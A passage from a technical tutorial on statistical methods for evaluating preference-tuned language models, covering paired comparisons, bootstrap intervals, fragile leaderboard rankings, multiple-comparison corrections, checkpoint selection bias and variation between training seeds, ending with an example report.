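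Clustered methods also work poorly when there are few clusters. Resampling whole templates raised coverage from 51 to 85 per cent, still short of the intended 95. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the same approach failed completely when all 40 tasks came from one repository, because there was no variation between repositories to measure. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage on the concentrated designs to between 93 and 98 per cent.

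Categories of prompts need not be treated as clusters if every version of the test set has the same mix. If each version has 100 coding prompts and 100 writing prompts, for example, the difference between the categories adds no random error. In Qiu's test on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ordinary intervals covered the true score 58 per cent of the time when each draw took whole categories and 99 per cent of the time when the mix stayed fixed. Kotawala found that treating MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters raised the number of unresolved gaps from four to six out of nine. The higher count is right for generalising to new subjects, but probably too pessimistic for someone interested only in those 14.

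### Comparing two policies by paired differences

Suppose policies A and B have win rates of 55 and 52 per cent against the same baseline on the same 500 prompts. Their standard errors are about 2.22 and 2.23 points. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.22² + 2.23²), or about 3.15 points.

But both policies probably do well on some prompts and badly on others. The evaluator can subtract B's verdict from A's on each prompt and calculate the standard error of the average difference. This is equivalent to

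SE of gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 2.2 points. The counts show where this comes from:

| | B beats the baseline | B loses to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A beats the baseline | 205 | 70 |
| A loses to the baseline | 55 | 170 |

The policies get the same verdict on 375 prompts, so the 3-point gap comes entirely from the other 125, where A wins 70 and B wins 55. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from −1.4 to +7.4 points, which includes zero, so even the paired comparison doesn't establish that A is better. Detecting a true gap of 3 points with 80 per cent power would take about 2,170 prompts, compared with about 4,340 without pairing.

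On 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired calculation typically reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Kotawala compares this with an unpaired formula attributed to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired. Kotawala also warns of a common mistake. For accuracies of 65 and 60 per cent with a correlation of 0.3, the comparison needs 1,028 questions. G\*Power and R's pwr package return 736 for each of two independent groups. Multiplying that by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing gives 515, half the number needed, because the adjustment should be applied to the combined variance of both models.

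Pairing works best together with repeated sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise in the models' answers from noise in the choice of questions. Pairing reduces only the second kind, so its benefit is small when the answers themselves vary a lot. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers from each model instead of one lowers the smallest gap detectable with 80 per cent power from about 13 points to about 7. (Miller gives 7.5, but the correlation he assumes leaves less variance after pairing than he calculates.)

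### Overlapping intervals

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their separate intervals overlap, which ignores the pairing. Suppose A's win rate is 56 per cent and B's is 51 per cent on 500 shared prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. Their intervals run from 51.6 to 60.4 and from 46.6 to 55.4, so they overlap by almost 4 points. But the interval for the gap runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points, which excludes zero.

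Comparing each policy's win rate with 50 per cent can suggest a difference between policies that the data don't support. With win rates of 55 per cent for A and 52 per cent for B, A's interval excludes a tie with the baseline and B's includes it. A developer could easily conclude that A has improved on the baseline and B has not, and therefore that A is better than B. The paired interval, which compares A and B directly, shows that the data don't establish that A is better.

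*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about shared items. It reports a tournament in which models and people predicted the success of the same 30 business projects, and it tests the difference between each pair of forecasters directly. Of the 253 differences, 96 are significant at the 90 per cent level, but the leading models do not differ significantly from each other.

### The bootstrap over prompts

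The bootstrap estimates an interval by resampling the evaluator's own data. For the gap between policies A and B, it works as follows:

1. Make a table with one row per prompt, containing the average verdict for A and for B.
2. Draw 500 rows at random with replacement. Some prompts will appear several times, and about 37 per cent will be missing.
3. Calculate both win rates and their gap from the drawn rows.
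4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 gaps and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

Drawing whole rows preserves the pairing. If prompts are clustered, the evaluator draws whole clusters instead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for example, resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

The bootstrap gives almost the same interval as the formula for a plain win rate on many prompts, and Miller considers it unnecessary in that case. It is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as an Elo rating or a length-controlled win rate, as long as the evaluator repeats the whole calculation, including any regression, on each resample. For win rates corrected with human labels, Fiedler resamples the labelled pairs and the test prompts separately so that the interval reflects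 uncertainty from both.

Bootstrap resampling can't add information that the original prompts lack. If a policy wins on all 20 prompts, it wins on all 20 in every resample, and the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small datasets, bootstrap intervals were about as unreliable as intervals based on the central limit theorem.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for a small set of votes whose removal would change the top model in a Bradley-Terry ranking. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the ratings to confirm the change.

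| Dataset | Source of verdicts | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two Chatbot Arena votes changed which of two GPT-4 versions ranked first. Both votes were losses by one GPT-4 version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses have an unusually large effect because they are very unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model.

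The percentages depend on the size of the dataset. In a head-to-head comparison without ties, a lead of 1.96 standard errors means about 1.96 × √n more wins than losses. That is 44 wins with 500 prompts, or 9 per cent of the data, and 438 wins with 50,000 prompts, or 0.9 per cent. A large dataset can establish a lead that a small percentage of votes would reverse. But two votes is far below either number, which suggests the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied.

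Huang and colleagues also found that rankings that use bootstrap intervals can be fragile. In some arenas, one model ranked first alone, but no longer did after they removed a small fraction of the votes. Random resampling rarely drops all the votes that most favour one model, so a bootstrap interval does little to reveal that a ranking depends on so few votes.

They suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also compares only six models, and wider gaps between ratings make any ranking harder to overturn. The data don't show which explanation is right. The method is probably most useful for finding influential comparisons, which an evaluator can read to check whether the verdicts make sense.

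### Many comparisons and the best checkpoint

A 95 per cent interval allows a 5 per cent chance of a false difference in each comparison, so the chance of at least one false difference grows with the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs showed a significant difference in 19 per cent of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4 per cent.

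The correction can remove many apparent findings. In the same work, six language models with about 7 billion parameters each answered 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 paired comparisons were significant before correction, and three remained significant after it. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, shows the combined effect of clustering and correction. Of 66 model pairs, 36 differed significantly when the evaluators resampled individual questions, 29 when they resampled groups of related documents, and 11 when they also applied the Bonferroni correction.

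Choosing the best checkpoint creates the same problem, even if the developer reports only one comparison. Suppose ten checkpoints are all truly tied with the SFT model, and assume independent errors, as the earlier example of sixteen equal checkpoints did. The win rate of the best-scoring checkpoint will then be inflated by an average of 1.54 standard errors, or about 3.4 points on 500 prompts.

That is the upper end of the inflation, because the checkpoints share prompts and their errors are correlated. An easy set of prompts raises all ten win rates together and doesn't affect which checkpoint comes first. Only the errors specific to each checkpoint matter, so the average inflation is

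1.54 × √(1 − correlation) standard errors

With a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.1 standard errors, or 2.4 points. Very similar checkpoints have a higher correlation and less inflation.

An ordinary confidence interval around the best of ten results is centred too high, because choosing the best result inflates the win rate. If the results were independent and every true win rate were 50 per cent, there would be a 22 per cent chance that at least one 95 per cent interval lay entirely above 50 per cent. A Bonferroni correction would reduce the risk of falsely claiming an improvement, but the reported win rate would still be inflated.

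The earlier remedy, measuring the chosen checkpoint on a second set of prompts, works because the random errors that helped it win on the first set don't affect its score on the second. But splitting AlpacaEval's 805 prompts in half leaves about 400 for the final measurement, which widens the margin of error from about ±3.5 points to about ±4.9.

Related prompts have to stay on the same side of the split. Qiu first divided GSM-Symbolic's templates separately within each difficulty level and found that most of the original questions in one part also appeared in the other, in easier or harder versions. The second set also can't be used during development. If the developer sees a disappointing result, trains five more checkpoints and reports the best score on the same prompts, those prompts have been used for selection, and an unbiased estimate requires a new set.

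## Variation between training runs, and what to report

A second set of prompts gives an unbiased win rate for the checkpoint a developer chose, but it doesn't show what win rate the developer would get by training again with a different seed. Any claim about the training method depends on that.

### Claims about a checkpoint and claims about a method

Suppose a developer trains one policy with PPO and another with DPO. On the same 5,000 prompts, the PPO policy's win rate against the SFT model is 4 points higher than the DPO policy's, with a paired interval from about 2.6 to 5.4. The PPO checkpoint is better than the DPO checkpoint on prompts of this kind. That is enough for someone choosing between the two, because they will use the exact weights the developer tested.

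"PPO works better than DPO" is a claim about future training runs. The developer has only one observation of each method to support it, however many prompts each policy answered. If another seed could easily change either win rate by 5 points, the 4-point lead may be due to chance.

A comparison of methods also depends on how carefully the developer tuned each one. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 19.2 to 10.4 per cent when β, the strength of the KL constraint, rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Changing the seed rarely has that large an effect, so a comparison is unfair even with many seeds if the developer properly tuned only one method.

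### Where randomness enters

Chance plays a part at every stage.

| Stage | What chance decides |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Initial weights, which text the model sees and in what order |
| SFT | Order of the demonstrations |
| Preference data | Which responses the model samples, who labels them |
| Reward-model training | Initial weights of the output layer, order of the pairs |
| DPO | Order of the pairs |
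| Reinforcement learning | Order of the prompts, every sampled response |
| Evaluation | Sampled responses, the judge's verdicts |

Developers who train an adapter (a small set of extra weights) instead of the whole model also start from random adapter weights. Chance can affect reinforcement learning the most, because each sampled response changes the policy and therefore the responses it samples next.

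"Three seeds" can mean very different things. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the seed controls the shuffling of the data, the order of the pairs and the initial weights of one layer, while the base model stays the same. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran every stage from SFT onwards, starting each later stage from the checkpoint with the same seed. Neither study drew new training examples for each seed, so neither measured the variation that comes from the choice of examples.

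Repeating only the PPO stage can badly understate the uncertainty in the final win rate. Suppose the reward model's seed and the PPO seed each shift the win rate with a standard deviation of 3 points. Ten PPO runs on a single reward model give an average with a standard error of √(9/1 + 9/10), or 3.1 points. Splitting the same ten runs across five reward models reduces the standard error to √(9/5 + 9/10), or 1.6 points.

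Outputs can also vary when the seed is fixed. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports this for the commercial language model it used.

### Reward models that look alike on test data

The reward model's seed matters more than its test accuracy suggests. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, changing only the seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, and repeated this at three sizes and for three tasks. Within each task and size, the 25 reward models had almost the same validation accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points.

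In best-of-16 sampling, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies, compared with 94 per cent of the time for two unrelated scorers. Each reward model also scored its own selections much higher than reward models from other pretraining runs did. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

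These are all reward scores, so they don't measure how much people's preferences would have varied. They also show that reward models fine-tuned from the same base model can share errors, even when each uses a different fine-tuning seed.

### A replication that kept its failed runs

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to reproduce OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. They trained the SFT model, the reward model and the PPO policy with four seeds at each size. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time.

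Two of the four PPO runs at the smallest size failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. Some of the outputs ran dozens of words together without spaces. Both runs had a higher training reward than the other two, even after the KL penalty, so choosing the run with the highest reward would have selected one of the failed runs.

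Luck was probably just part of the cause, because the smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 per cent of pairs, which gave the policies trained on them a poor target. With one seed, though, the team could have reported either a success or a severe failure at that size.

The reward models' overall validation accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 points between seeds, but their mean reward varied by 0.9 to 2.4 units. An evaluator therefore has to normalise reward scores before averaging them across seeds.

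A failed run makes the average hard to interpret. Suppose four runs have win rates of 62, 60, 18 and 16 per cent. Their mean is 39 per cent, which is not close to any of the four results. The mean of the two good runs is 61 per cent, but this leaves out the fact that half the runs failed. The developer should report all four win rates. If the developer normally discards collapsed runs and retrains, the 61 per cent is also worth reporting, provided the rule for discarding runs was fixed before the developer saw the test results and the reported training compute includes the discarded runs.

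### Seed studies from 2026

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) measures how much win rates vary between seeds. It trains a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model three times with its own method, GAPO, and three times with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The average win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 38.2 per cent for GAPO and 33.8 per cent for SimPO. The reported standard deviations give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 7 points for the gap, so the lead is unlikely to be due to variation between seeds. On length-controlled win rates, GAPO's worst run (33.9 per cent) still beat SimPO's best (33.0 per cent). The paper lists the seed used during development separately, so the average excludes a run that may have influenced the settings.

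Other studies repeated training but measured something else:

- Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, used DPO to train a model that reconstructs a text from another model's internal activations.
- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code.
- Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, using SFT alone.

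Liu and colleagues compared five combinations of SFT, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. They measured how often a model's survey answers matched those of one political group rather than another.

| Study | Training repeated | Runs per setting | Measure | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Where It Matters* | GAPO; SimPO | 3 | **Win rate** | 0.5; 1.4 points |
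| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO and a variant | 3 | Task scores | 0.3–0.5 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | DPO | 5 | Gain in two judge scores (0 to 1) | 0.010; 0.009 |
| Liu and colleagues | SFT, DPO and GRPO in sequence | 3 | Agreement with a group | 1.2–7.6 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning | 3 | Coding problems solved | 0.5 or less (32B); about 0.7–1.0 (7B) |
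| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT | 3 | Accuracy | 4.4 points |

The standard deviations differ too much, even within one study, for a developer to borrow one from another paper. When Liu and colleagues applied GRPO after SFT, the standard deviation was 6.4 points for Qwen and OLMo but 2.5 for Llama. For DPO after SFT, it was lower, at 1.2 to 2.3 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's sampling during training adds randomness, though the Llama result doesn't fit that explanation well.

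In the Greek study, three runs with the same data, settings and test questions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent, so a single run can be misleading. The low run left out the requested answer line on 41 per cent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the others, so part of the drop came from formatting. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had written down five conclusions about data and training recipes from smaller differences before they tried new seeds, and they withdrew all five. But the typical length of the model's reasoning changed little between runs (132 to 152 words), so a seed can have a large effect on one measure and little on another. The researchers warn that their results may be more sensitive to the seed than those of ordinary models, because their models activate only some of their weights for each token.

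Repeating training cannot remove a bias that all the runs share. Zhao and colleagues found average gains of 0.089 and 0.070, many times the standard deviation between seeds, but the model that judged those gains had also supplied most of the training reward. The five runs therefore show that DPO reliably raises that judge's scores, but they are weaker evidence that the reconstructions got better.

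### A parallel from mathematical reasoning

In work on mathematical reasoning, even claims about individual checkpoints have been unreliable. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine released models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Scores varied most on small tests such as AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

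In one reassessment of several small models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, the gains on AIME'24 fell entirely within the starting model's range of variation. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points. The paper recommends averaging scores over at least ten evaluation runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues never retrained a model, so their figures exclude training variation. Win rates on hundreds of prompts also have much less sampling noise than scores on 30 problems. Their work is still relevant because the original papers treated one result from a noisy process as a property of a method, and reports based on a single training run can make the same mistake.

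### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

Suppose S training runs of one method all answer the same n prompts. Each verdict is the sum of the method's overall win rate, an effect of the prompt, an effect of the training run and a remainder. If these parts are independent, the variance of the average win rate is

prompt variance/n + seed variance/S + residual variance/(nS)

Prompt variance arises because the policy does better on some prompts than on others in every run. Seed variance arises because some runs are better than others across all prompts. The residual covers everything else, such as a run that happens to do well on one prompt, random sampling of responses and noise in the judge.

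The seed variance is divided only by S, so adding prompts can't reduce that term. The table gives the standard error of the average win rate for a prompt variance of 0.10 and a residual variance of 0.15, both invented.

| Runs | Prompts | Seed deviation of 1 point | Seed deviation of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 500 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
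| 10 | 500 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

If the standard deviation between training seeds is 5 points, a single run would have a standard error of 5 points even with a million prompts. If it is 1 point, collecting ten times as many prompts reduces the standard error more than training the model three or even ten times.

The spread in measured win rates also slightly overstates the seed deviation, because it includes the residual. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a residual variance of 0.15 would by itself produce a spread of √(0.15/805), or 1.4 points. That equals the spread reported for SimPO, so those runs may have differed less in quality than in measured win rate.

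### Comparing two methods with three runs each

Suppose three runs of method A have win rates of 53, 57 and 61 per cent against the SFT model, and three runs of method B have 52, 55 and 58. The averages are 57 and 55, and the standard deviations are 4 and 3. The standard error of the 2-point gap is

√(4²/3 + 3²/3) ≈ 2.9 points

The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small here, because three runs give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation. Student's t distribution, which allows for this, gives a multiplier of 2.78 for two groups of three. The 95 per cent interval is therefore 2 ± 8 points, or −6 to +10, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for either method.

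With 5,000 prompts, each method has 15,000 verdicts. An evaluator who treats them all as independent gets 2 ± 1.1 points, which looks like a clear win for A. Averaging within each run first, then computing the interval from the run averages, avoids this mistake. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* uses three test episodes for each of ten seeds and computes its intervals from the ten seed averages instead of the 30 episodes.

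The ±8 interval treats the prompts as fixed. An evaluator can also account for the choice of prompts by adding the variance it contributes to the gap. If prompts contribute a standard error of 1 point, the total standard error rises only from 2.9 to 3.1 points, because most of the variance comes from the seeds.

Pairing can help if the runs share real sources of randomness. Suppose A's and B's first runs started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same reward model, and likewise for the other two pairs. The differences within pairs are 1, 2 and 3 points, which gives a much narrower interval of 2 ± 2.5 that still includes zero. Using the same seed number in two different training programs doesn't justify pairing, because the programs may use the random numbers for different things.

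### How many runs a comparison needs

To detect a true gap between two methods with 80 per cent power, each method needs about

2 × (2.80 × seed deviation / gap)²

runs. This assumes enough prompts that their error hardly matters.

| Seed deviation | To detect a 2-point gap | To detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points | 8 runs per method | 2 |
| 3 points | 36 | 6 |
| 5 points | 98 | 16 |

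The smallest run counts are too low because the formula treats the standard deviation across seeds as known. A developer who gets an answer of two should train at least three or four runs.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of that deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Using a stricter target of 90 per cent power, they calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method. With the deviation at the low end of the interval, it would take about 3 runs, and at the high end about 400. Even 11 exceeded their budget. Their three runs were still worthwhile because they showed that the single-run comparisons were unreliable.

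### When a run is too expensive to repeat

If developers of a large model cannot repeat a training run because it takes weeks on thousands of chips, they can narrow their claim. They don't need a second run to show that the new checkpoint beats their previous one, which is usually what customers want to know. They do need one to show that a new training method adds 3 points, even if a second run is impractical.

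Developers can also repeat the stages that take less compute. With one finished SFT model, they can train several reward models and apply best-of-n with each, which shows how much the choice of reward model matters before any reinforcement learning. They can instead save a PPO run halfway and finish it several times with different seeds. The spread in results will underestimate the variation between full runs, because these runs share the first half, but a large spread would still be enough to rule out a confident claim about the method.

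A full replication with a small model is the best substitute for repeating the large run, although its seed deviation may not match the large model's. In the coding experiments, 7-billion-parameter models varied more than 32-billion-parameter ones, and Huang and colleagues report collapsed runs only at their smallest model size. Both results suggest that a small replication overestimates the large model's spread. That pattern can't be relied on, however, because the 4.4-point deviation in the Greek study came from a 35-billion-parameter model. A small replication also can't show that the method's advantage holds at the larger size.

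*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning, gives another rule: one seed is defensible if the variation within the trial is small enough to bound the result. Its example is a trial of EAGLE-3, a technique for generating text faster, in which results varied little between prompts and sampling temperatures. The book puts the uncertainty at ±2 points. Those checks can support a claim about the trained system, but they can't show how much the results would differ after a second training run, because none of them changes the training seed.

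The book's other advice is useful with any number of seeds. It recommends pinning software versions from the start. If a result from one run doesn't reproduce, it recommends checking for a changed library or script before blaming the seed.

### What recent papers report

Papers on preference tuning differ widely in which parts of an experiment they repeat. *LSC-DPO* reports one AlpacaEval win rate for each method and setting, with no measure of spread. In its main setting, the length-controlled win rate is 19.2 per cent for DPO, 19.6 for a variant called ε-DPO and 22.7 for the paper's own method. These figures don't show whether the order would hold with new seeds. The 0.4-point gap between DPO and ε-DPO could easily vanish. The advantage of the paper's own method is more credible because it also leads by a wide margin at every other setting of β.

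*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports win rates with the standard errors that AlpacaEval's software computes. For DPO on Llama 3, the win rate is 16.8 per cent and the standard error is 1.3 points, the same value the prompt-level formula gives for 805 verdicts. The paper presents the standard errors as evidence of how stable each training objective is, but they don't measure variation between training runs.

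In *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025), each main result comes from one training run and one evaluation. On one dataset, rerunning the judge three times changed the win rates little, and averages over three SFT runs for each of two models were close to the single-run results. Reporting these two checks separately is good practice because judge noise and training variation have different remedies. Judge noise also depends on the benchmark. *SGDPO* (2025) had GPT score identical responses repeatedly and found noticeably more variation on AlpacaEval 2 than on MT-Bench.

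*Random Is Hard to Beat* goes further and publishes means and variances over several seeds, the seed numbers, the judge prompts and the configuration files. Readers still have to check whether a "±" in any of these papers comes from repeated training, repeated sampling of responses, repeated judging of the same responses, or a single set of verdicts.

### A model report of one comparison

The report below uses invented data and the win rates from the example above. It covers whether method A trains better policies than method B, and whether the checkpoint chosen for release beats the SFT model.

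| Item | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The SFT model from which every run started, with the same sampling settings as the policies |
| Judge | Named model and version, full prompt published. No known relation to the model that labelled the preference pairs |
| Prompts | 2,000 test prompts from real users, one per user, none of them in the training or development data |
| Order of answers | Both orders, averaged for each prompt. The judge reversed its verdict on 11% of prompts |
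| Ties | Half a win. Release checkpoint: 53% wins, 31% losses, 16% ties |
| Median length | SFT model 210 tokens, method A 248, method B 241. Where lengths differ by less than 10%, the release checkpoint wins 58% |
| KL from the SFT model, whole response | A: 18, 21 and 24 nats. B: 17, 20 and 23 nats |
| Training seeds | Three per method. Each run trains its own reward model and policy. All runs share the SFT model and the preference pairs |
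| Failed runs | None excluded. One run of B restarted with the same seed after a disk failure |
| Checkpoint choice | Best of eight per run on 500 development prompts. The same prompts decided which run to release, before anyone saw the test results |
| Win rate of each run | A: 53%, 57% and 61%. B: 52%, 55% and 58% |
| Release checkpoint against the SFT model | 61 ± 2%. The interval covers the choice of prompts, for this checkpoint and this judge |
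| Same comparison, corrected with human labels | 59 ± 6%, from 200 randomly chosen pairs. The interval covers the choice of prompts and of labelled pairs |
| Method A minus method B | +2 ± 8 points. The interval covers reward-model and policy seeds, for these prompts, this SFT model and these preference pairs |
| Conclusion | People prefer the release checkpoint to the SFT model on prompts like these. The data do not show which method is better |
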